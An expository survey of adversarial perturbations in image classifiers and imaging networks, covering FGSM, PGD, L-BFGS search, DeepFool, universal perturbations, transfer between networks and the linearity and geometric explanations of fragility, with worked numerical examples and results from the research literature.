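# Adversarial perturbations in image classifiers and the study of instability in segmentation, reconstruction and other imaging tasks

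## Networks, images and what counts as a small perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by search to damage a neural network's output as much as possible. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers found in 2013 that a change too small to see could make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. Researchers have since run the same kind of search on networks that outline objects, estimate motion, sharpen photographs and turn raw scanner data into medical images. The medical case is the most worrying because a radiologist looking at a reconstructed scan has no original to check it against.

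### Images as vectors, networks as functions

A digital image has one brightness value per pixel if it is greyscale and three if it is in colour. Listing these values in a fixed order gives a vector, x. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a widely used research dataset, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, so each one is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness), and researchers often divide by 255 to give a range of 0 to 1.

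A neural network is a function that takes such a vector and returns an output. It alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, and a large network has many millions of weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a measure of error, called the loss, on examples with known answers. The training program decides whether to raise or lower each weight by computing a gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight.

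We can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input x, which gives one slope for every pixel value. If the slope is positive, brightening the pixel raises the error, and the steeper the slope, the faster the error rises. An attacker can use these slopes to choose which pixels to change, and whether to brighten or darken them, to damage the output.

### Norms and budgets

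Researchers commonly use one of two norms to define a "small" perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm.

A typical perturbation limit for colour photographs is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Every pixel value in the image can then change at the same time, each by up to about 3 per cent of the full range in either direction, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108.

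Whether a perturbation counts as small can depend heavily on whether it is measured in the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing only one pixel from black to white produces nearly the same ℓ2 norm, 1.73, but an ℓ∞ norm about 32 times larger.

Neither norm is a model of human vision. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) worked mainly with ℓ∞ and left better measures of perceived similarity to later research. They also pointed out that a budget can be too large to be meaningful, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey that no classifier could label. Their budgets were 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for handwritten digits, which is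 nearly ten times as large relative to the pixel range. A claim that a network is robust is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the budget.

### The attack as a search

With a budget in place, the attack is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, t the right answer, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The loss varies in a complicated way within the permitted region, so no practical method is guaranteed to find its maximum. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) requires the least computation. It computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves to the nearest point inside it.

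An invented image of two pixels, with values 100 and 150, shows the difference. Let a and b be the changes to the first and second pixels, and suppose the error grows by 10a − 4b + ab. The slopes are then 10 + b for the first pixel and a − 4 for the second. The budget is 8 in the ℓ∞ norm, and each step has size 3.

| Step | Slopes before the step | Change after the step | Change after clipping to ±8 | Added error |
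|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, −4) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | 33 |
| 2 | (7, −1) | (6, −6) | (6, −6) | 48 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (9, −3) | (8, −3) | 68 |
| 4 | (7, 4) | (11, 0) | (8, 0) | 80 |
| 5 | (10, 4) | (11, 3) | (8, 3) | 92 |
| 6 | (13, 4) | (11, 6) | (8, 6) | 104 |
| 7 | (16, 4) | (11, 9) | (8, 8) | 112 |

At first, darkening the second pixel increases the error. Once the first pixel has brightened by more than 4, the slope for the second pixel changes sign, and PGD starts brightening that pixel instead. It finishes at the image (108, 158), the worst point within the budget. FGSM uses only the initial slopes, so it moves directly to (108, 142), which increases the error by 48. Random noise of the same size adds no error on average if it is independent in the two pixels and equally likely to brighten or darken each one.

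The name "projected gradient descent" is a misnomer, since the method tries to increase the loss. Cevher (2024), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and describes the basic method as a form of gradient ascent. Mądry and colleagues reconcile the name with the method by describing it as descent on the negative of the loss. Using only the sign of each slope makes the step size easier to choose. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker returns to the permitted region by shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε instead of clipping each value.

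Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true worst case by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but reached very similar errors, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment doesn't prove this, and they acknowledged that isolated perturbations with larger errors might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

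Experimenters usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried within the budget. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2017 paper, trained to resist attack, labelled 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty steps. Robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, because a stronger attack can lower it for the same network.

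### Why labels jump and images need not

The tasks in the following sections differ in what the network returns. A classifier returns one label for the whole image. A segmentation network returns a label for every pixel, such as "road" or "liver". A restoration or reconstruction network returns another image, whose values can vary continuously.

A classifier that labels one photograph "cat" and another "dog" must change its label somewhere as the first is gradually blended into the second. Two blends on either side of that change can be arbitrarily similar. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves more generally that, on a connected set of inputs, a classifier is continuous only if it gives every input the same label. Most networks first compute a continuous score for each label, and the discontinuity comes from picking the highest score. The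 resulting function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps between the flat parts, as *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) describes it.

*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) argues that because there is a boundary between labels, some inputs must lie arbitrarily close to it. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the boundary lies near a clear, ordinary photograph of a cat. A classifier's labels could in principle change only among ambiguous blends that nobody would photograph. The 2013 discovery of adversarial perturbations was surprising because the labels turned out to change so close to ordinary pictures.

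Segmentation repeats the jump at each pixel, so an attack may spoil a small patch of the output or nearly all of it. With reconstruction there is no boundary to cross, as Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, point out, and damage becomes a matter of degree. The usual way to express the degree is the Lipschitz constant. Let R be a reconstruction map, meaning any method, learned or classical, that turns measurements y into an image. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

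‖R(y₁) − R(y₂)‖ ≤ L ‖y₁ − y₂‖

holds for every pair of measurements. If L is 2, a perturbation of size 0.1 can move the reconstruction by 0.2 at most.

Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* that standard networks are continuous and have a Lipschitz constant L, but that it may be very large. A continuous function can change so steeply that a user could not tell the change from a jump. Computing L exactly is intractable in general, even for a two-layer network, but each successful attack gives a lower bound on it. A small L does not by itself make a method good, since a useless method that returns the same image whatever the scanner measures has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

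### Reconstruction from incomplete measurements

A medical scanner does not record an image directly. It records measurements that depend on the image through

y = Ax + e

where A, the forward operator, is the map from an image to its measurements and e is noise. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A computes Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the picture. In computed tomography (CT) it sums the density of the body along many straight lines. Recovering x from y is called an inverse problem.

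Measuring takes time, and in CT it also exposes the patient to radiation, so scanners often collect fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested MRI networks that used between 15 and 60 per cent of the full set of samples. The missing measurements leave part of the image undetermined. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of our two pixels. The images (100, 150), (125, 125) and (90, 160) all give 250, so the measurement can't distinguish them. Changes to the image that leave the measurements the same make up the kernel of A, also called its null space. In this example, they are the changes that add to one pixel what they take from the other. Changes near the kernel but outside it are almost as troublesome, because they alter y by less than the noise does.

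Every method therefore has to bring in some assumption about what images look like. Sparse regularisation, the classical approach, looks for an image that fits the data and has few edges, or few large coefficients when written as a sum of wavelets (short wave patterns at different positions and scales). One form of it is total variation (TV) minimisation, which solves

minimise ½‖Ax − y‖² + α TV(x)

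TV(x) is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and α sets the weight of this sum relative to the data fit. Given the sum 250, TV minimisation returns (125, 125), which is wrong if the true values were (100, 150). Two pixels with one measurement is close to the worst possible case, however, and the assumption of low total variation works well on real images with many more measurements. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) write in *The troublesome kernel* that sparse regularisation had been the state of the art in many reconstruction tasks for about fifteen years, and that compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which it is accurate and stable.

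Even without a network, choosing how strongly to regularise involves a trade-off. Auras and colleagues tested Tikhonov regularisation, an older method related to TV that penalises squared differences and so tends to blur edges, on artificial signals with 1,024 values and half as many measurements. With light smoothing, a one-step attack raised the squared error from 4.39 to 86.37. With heavy smoothing, the attack raised the error only from 30.85 to 51.45, but the reconstruction was badly blurred even before the attack.

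Learned methods take their assumption from examples. Developers train a network on pairs of images and measurements until its output is close to the true image on average. Some networks go straight from y to the image, while others clean up a crude classical reconstruction. Unrolled networks follow the steps of a classical algorithm, including applying A, but replace some of the steps with learned components. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that an unrolled network trained in this way does not, in general, minimise the classical objective, so the classical guarantees do not automatically apply.

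PGD needs little change for any of these. There is no label to get wrong, so the attacker maximises the distance ‖R(y + δ) − R(y)‖ instead. The attacker can also perturb the image, as in most of the tests by Antun and colleagues. A change r to the image then changes the measurements by Ar.

### Scoring the damage

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the ratio of the squared maximum possible pixel value to the mean squared error of a reconstruction, expressed in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of ten decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Mean intersection over union is the usual score for segmentation. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to that class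 by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over all classes.

A good average score can hide a serious error. A 512-by-512-pixel scan that is perfect except for a false 10-by-10-pixel spot, too bright by a fifth of the intensity range, has a PSNR of about 48 decibels. Changing every pixel by 8/255, which might not trouble a radiologist, gives a worse PSNR of 30 decibels. False details that look realistic are called hallucinations, and Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) warn in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that root mean squared error and SSIM often fail to reveal them.

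The 2013 discovery of adversarial perturbations concerned deep networks that classify images, so it could not show on its own whether the fragility came from deep networks, from classification, or from the problem being solved. Studying reconstruction offers a way to separate these possibilities. Antun and colleagues observed that a yes-or-no decision about an image is "necessarily discontinuous", whereas stable and accurate methods exist for recovering an image from Fourier samples, and they found it paradoxical that networks should be unstable there too. But reconstruction also has a difficulty that affects every method, learned or classical, because the measurements contain no information about image components in the kernel of the measurement operator.

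## How the fragility of image classifiers was found

Christian Szegedy and his colleagues discovered adversarial perturbations of deep networks while trying to interpret the networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, recounts that they wanted to see which features of an image determined its label. They looked for the smallest change that would alter the label and expected it to reshape the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

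### The smallest change that alters a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here x is the image, f the classifier, r the perturbation and l a wrong label the attacker chooses in advance. This search looks for the smallest r that makes f assign the label l, whereas PGD maximises the error within a fixed limit on the size of r.

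A label has no slope to follow, so the group worked with the loss instead:

minimise c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

L is small when the network confidently gives the perturbed image the label l, and c sets the penalty on large perturbations. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, and if c is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so the group repeated the search with different values of c. For each value, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a version of a standard optimization method that keeps every pixel value within its range. L-BFGS uses successive gradients to estimate how the gradient changes. Like PGD, the search can miss the optimum.

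Szegedy and colleagues tried the search on very different networks. The smallest classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Some of these were linear classifiers, which compute one weighted sum of the pixels per digit and pick the digit with the highest sum, and others had two hidden layers. The larger networks were AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories, and a network of about a billion weights that had learned from ten million YouTube images without labels. The group added a car detector to this last network.

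The search succeeded on every image tried, for every network. For AlexNet, the average distortion (the root mean square change per pixel value) over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels. AlexNet labelled all the perturbed photographs in the published figure "ostrich", and according to the paper, these examples were picked strictly at random.

It took larger changes, averaging between 0.058 and 0.14, to make the MNIST networks misclassify every digit. Random noise was far less harmful. When the group added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits became hard for a person to read, but about half were still classified correctly. A perturbation about one-sixteenth that size, found by search, made one of the two-layer networks misclassify every digit.

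They also tried to put an upper bound on the instability. A network is a chain of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For AlexNet's eight layers of weights, they calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to roughly 790,000. They note that small bounds would rule out adversarial perturbations, but a bound this large allows an enormous change in the output without showing that one occurs.

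### Perturbations that carry over to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a minimal perturbation exploits some accident of a single network's training. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B were trained on the first half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layout as A but was trained on the second half. The group then perturbed the test images for each network in turn and ran all three networks on the results. On clean test images, each network made errors about 2 per cent of the time.

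| Perturbation made for | Average size | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

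At their original size the perturbations transferred weakly. Between networks trained on different halves, they caused errors on 5 to 8 per cent of the digits, against a little over 2 per cent for random noise. This is partly a result of how the group made them, since a minimal perturbation only just changes the answer of its own network. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 raised those error rates to between 22 and 50 per cent, while noise of the same size still did almost nothing. (The authors describe the enlargement as 40 per cent on average, but their own figures imply about two-thirds.)

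A second experiment compared different kinds of classifier. Perturbations made for a heavily constrained linear classifier caused one of the two-layer networks to misclassify 48.1 per cent of the images, though it had made no errors on them before. Those perturbations were also the largest in the experiment, at 0.14. Perturbations made for the same two-layer network produced 21.1 per cent errors on the linear classifier, but this is little evidence of transfer because the linear classifier already got 21.2 per cent of the undistorted images wrong.

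### An earlier line of work in computer security

Researchers in computer security had been fooling classifiers for almost a decade by then. Biggio and Roli trace the work back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words in a spam email could get it past a linear filter. Nonlinear classifiers seemed safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025 per cent of the files. Biggio and Roli attribute the low success rate to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones.

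Šrndić and Laskov then joined a group that built a stronger attack. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used the gradient of the classifier's own score, g(x), which is positive for files the classifier treats as malicious. The attacker lowers g(x) while keeping the modified file within a maximum distance of the original. The search method is essentially PGD, though it was not called that.

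The group illustrated the method on MNIST with a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They trained it on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s and let the attacker change pixel brightness by a total of 5,000 levels, or about six per pixel on average. The attack altered a 3 so that the classifier labelled it 7, though the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

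Their main experiment used PDF files, which the classifier judged by how often certain keywords occurred. An attacker can add keywords to a PDF easily but can't remove them without risking damage to the file, so the search could only increase the counts. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear classifier.

Neural networks at first appeared much harder to fool, because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stalled. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the attack towards the features of typical legitimate files. This gave the search a direction, and it fooled the networks far more often, so much of their apparent robustness had come from the weakness of the first search.

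In a transfer experiment in the same paper, an attacker with no access to the classifier trained a substitute of the same type on only 100 samples, using labels obtained from the target. Attacks prepared against the substitute got past the target almost as often as attacks prepared with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli, who both co-wrote the paper, call this the first demonstration that adversarial examples transfer. They describe the two groups' discoveries as parallel. Szegedy's group went further in one respect, by showing transfer between networks that differed in design and had not been trained to imitate one another.

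Biggio and Roli also object to searching for the smallest perturbation. An attacker who wants to get past a filter will use the largest perturbation allowed to produce a confident mistake, because a slight adjustment of the classifier would undo an attack that stopped at the decision boundary. Biggio and Roli therefore consider minimal perturbations a good measure of a classifier's sensitivity but a poor measure of its security. Sensitivity may well be more relevant for a medical scanner, since usually nobody is attacking it.

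### One step instead of a search

L-BFGS took seconds or longer per image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with FGSM, which needs only one formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the network's weights, x the image, y its correct label and η the resulting perturbation. The method is based on the hypothesis that networks respond nearly linearly to small changes, in which case one step is enough.

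Their demonstration became the best-known picture in the field. It shows a photograph of a panda, a pattern that looks like coloured static, and the sum of the two, which GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a gibbon. The perturbation had an ε of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest change in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

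The group also measured error rates over whole test sets, with these results:

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Errors after the attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The networks were wrong slightly less often than the linear classifier but assigned much higher confidence to their wrong answers.

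The MNIST figures come from visible changes to the images. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, about four times the typical distortion in the 2013 experiments on digits. Goodfellow and colleagues still treated it as small, reasoning that each pixel in a digit is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can read the perturbed digits without difficulty.

They found that perturbations transferred strongly between networks at this budget when they trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their answers. Perturbations designed against all twelve gave the combined classifier an error rate of 91.1 per cent. Those designed against a single network still gave 87.9 per cent, so the other eleven provided very little protection.

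Different classifiers also tended to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues took images that had fooled a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to stored reference points, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Both figures are well above what independent guesses among nine wrong digits would produce. The group took the agreement as support for their linear explanation.

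*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of attacks on image datasets, still uses the method. It is fast, but its single fixed step doesn't show how small the perturbation could have been and still fooled the classifier.

### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for a faster way to estimate the smallest adversarial perturbation. They dropped the target label and counted any change of label. The length of this perturbation is then the distance from the image to the nearest boundary between labels.

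For a linear classifier with two labels, this distance has an exact formula. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b a constant, and let the sign of f decide the label. To bring an image x₀ to the boundary, the perturbation r must cancel the score:

w·r = −f(x₀)

Many perturbations satisfy this equation. Any of them can be split into a part parallel to w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles leaves the score unchanged and only adds length, so the shortest perturbation has none. It must then have the form r = t·w for some number t. Substituting this gives t‖w‖² = −f(x₀), and therefore

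r = −(f(x₀) / ‖w‖²) · w, with length |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖

We can try this on the two-pixel image (100, 150), with an invented score of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 890. The image scores 10, and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, so the formula gives r = (−1.2, −1.6). This perturbation has length 2 and moves the image to (98.8, 148.4), where the score is zero. Darkening only the first pixel would take a change of 3.33 to reach zero. Darkening both equally, as FGSM would, takes 1.43 each. That perturbation is slightly longer in the ℓ2 norm, at 2.02, but smaller in the ℓ∞ norm, because no pixel changes by as much as 1.6. DeepFool has a version for each norm.

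A deep network's score is curved, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival label and steps towards the nearest boundary. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent so that the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough, but they had no guarantee that the result was the smallest possible perturbation.

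They compared the three methods by the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length. The times are for one image.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 100% (0.02 s) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 12% (0.18 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% (0.51 s) | 3.5% (0.05 s) | not reported |
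| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.8 s) | 4.7% (0.08 s) | not reported |

DeepFool's perturbations were as small as those from L-BFGS or slightly smaller, and it found them in a small fraction of the time. The large gap to FGSM is harder to interpret, because the group gave FGSM one value of ε for a whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images, so many images received a bigger change than they needed. They also measured length in the ℓ2 norm, whereas FGSM takes the best linear step for the ℓ∞ norm. When they repeated the comparison in the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with four to five times in the ℓ2 norm.

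The choice of attack could still change conclusions about a network's robustness. The group retrained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM overestimated the improvement and missed an early loss that DeepFool detected.

### One pattern for almost every image

All these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single pattern could change how a network classifies most images.

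Their algorithm builds the pattern, v, from many small DeepFool perturbations. It starts with v at zero and goes through a collection of images. If adding v to an image already changes the label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that would change the label, and the algorithm adds it to v. If v now exceeds its size limit, the algorithm brings it back within the limit before the next image. It repeats the pass until v fools the network on a chosen share of the collection.

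The group built patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on 50,000 others. They limited each pattern to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4 per cent of the norm of an average image, or to an ℓ∞ norm of 10 brightness levels. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the ℓ∞ pattern built for VGG-19 to all six networks.

| Network | Own pattern, ℓ2 | Own pattern, ℓ∞ | Pattern made for VGG-19, ℓ∞ |
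|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 58.0% |

These figures are fooling rates, the share of images whose label changed. They differ from error rates because they also count label changes on images that were mislabelled to begin with, and CaffeNet mislabelled over 40 per cent of the clean images. Random patterns had far less effect; with an ℓ2 length of 2,000, they changed CaffeNet's label on only 10 per cent of images. Across all pairs of different networks, transferred patterns had fooling rates between 39 and 74 per cent.

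Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a pattern from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, and it still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of new images. Shuffling the images produced different patterns for the same network, with little overlap between them. The networks tended to give perturbed images one of a small number of "dominant" labels.

A universal pattern has to be larger than a perturbation fitted to one image. DeepFool needed 0.27 per cent of the image's length on average to fool CaffeNet, so the 4 per cent allowed for a universal pattern is about fifteen times as much. But the attacker can compute the pattern once and add it to any image without further access to the network. "Universal adversarial perturbations" suggests that the boundaries near different images run in related directions, which would also help explain the fragility.

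### What work on other tasks took from these papers

Researchers studying other imaging tasks also searched for small damaging changes, but they changed the objective of the search. For segmentation and object detection, Xie, Wang and colleagues summed the loss over many pixels or candidate objects instead of using one loss for the whole image (*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, 2017). Reconstruction required a larger adjustment because there is no change of label to show that an attack has succeeded. The experimenter has to decide how large a perturbation to allow or how much damage to count as a failure, and the conclusion can depend on that decision.

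Work on image reconstruction also adopted the way Szegedy and colleagues presented their results. They printed each original image and its perturbed copy on either side of the difference between them, magnified ten times. Readers can see that the two photographs look alike, even though the classifier labelled them differently. In reconstruction the outputs are images too, so a figure can show two nearly identical inputs and two visibly different results. Such a figure proves that a failure is possible but does not show how common it is, which is why the random selection in the 2013 paper mattered.

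The transfer test first showed that separately trained classifiers share weaknesses. Researchers can also use it in image reconstruction, applying a perturbation made for a network to a classical method to see whether that method fails too. The first transfer results suggest caution in interpreting this test, because a method can withstand a perturbation made for another method and still be just as fragile to one made for itself. In the 2013 experiment, network C mislabelled only 5.9 per cent of the digits perturbed for network A, but it mislabelled all the digits perturbed for C itself, even though those perturbations were slightly smaller.

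## Why a small perturbation changes a classifier's answer

Early experiments found that random noise has almost no effect at sizes where a perturbation found by search changes every label, and that a perturbation made for one network often works on another. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial images form pockets of extremely low probability. A test set would hardly ever include such an image by chance, but the pockets would lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Later researchers proposed more specific causes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the field now expects several causes to contribute.

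### Amplification from layer to layer

A change that grows a little at each layer can be large by the last one. Szegedy and colleagues used the weights of each layer to calculate an upper bound of roughly 790,000 on this growth in AlexNet. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, adds constants, and sets negative results to zero. W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value. Setting negative values to zero can't push two vectors further apart, and neither can max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The largest singular value of W is therefore an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant.

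The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. All eight exceed 1, so a perturbation can start growing in the first layer. The product of the bounds leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers.

The most a network actually stretches a perturbation may be far less than this product. To reach the product, each of the eight layers would have to output its most-stretched direction along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 2, so the product allows fourfold growth, but the two layers together return every input unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues also noted that the bounds do not explain why perturbations transfer.

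### Many small changes that add up

Many researchers first blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite: networks behave too much like linear functions, and a linear function of many inputs is easy to shift. Consider a classifier that computes a score w·x, where w is a list of weights. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. With n values and an average weight of size m, the score rises by

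ε · m · n

The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are, while the shift grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. The aligned perturbation then shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The aligned shift is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. When the weights differ in size, this ratio becomes ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ (the sum of the absolute weights divided by the length of w), which is smaller but still large unless a few weights are much larger than the rest.

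Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case. Their classifier had an error rate of 1.6 per cent at telling handwritten 3s from 7s, which the attack raised to 99 per cent with ε at 0.25. The attack added one pattern, the signs of the weights, to the digits of one class and subtracted it from those of the other. A person looking at this pattern would see nothing in it that separates a 3 from a 7.

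If random changes cancel in a weighted sum, training on noisy images should do very little to help a network resist changes aligned with its weights. In a second test, the group trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. The attack caused errors on 89.4 per cent of the digits when training used no noise, 86.2 per cent when the noise moved each pixel by exactly ε, and 90.4 per cent when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε.

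The linear account explains well why noise has little effect, but the number of pixels cannot be the whole cause of fragility. Doubling a picture's resolution in both directions gives it four times as many pixels, but a classifier could give each pixel a quarter of the weight, and the aligned shift would be the same as before. Fragility also requires the weights to be large, in total, compared with the differences between the classes, and training determines whether they are. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that a network with enough hidden units can approximate any function, including one that resists perturbation, but that ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

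### How near the boundary lies

The same factor of √n appears in distances. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies at a distance r from an image. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length r. A random perturbation in n dimensions is mostly parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√n of its length perpendicular to it. Random noise must therefore have a length of roughly r√n before it is likely to cross.

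The 2013 experiments on digits are consistent with this explanation. The smallest perturbations for network A averaged 0.062 per pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the boundary was 0.062 × √784 ≈ 1.74 away. Noise of 0.06 per pixel typically moves an image only 0.06 towards any given flat boundary, about 1/29 of that distance, so it caused hardly any extra errors. DeepFool needed only a few linear steps, which also suggests that boundaries are fairly flat close to ordinary images. But none of this explains why r is small.

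Some geometric arguments try to show that adversarial examples are inevitable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) list work by Gilmer and colleagues and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by Shafahi and colleagues among the geometric explanations. A known property of spheres shows how an argument for inevitability can work. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. Even then, half of all the points on the sphere lie within about 0.042 of an error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

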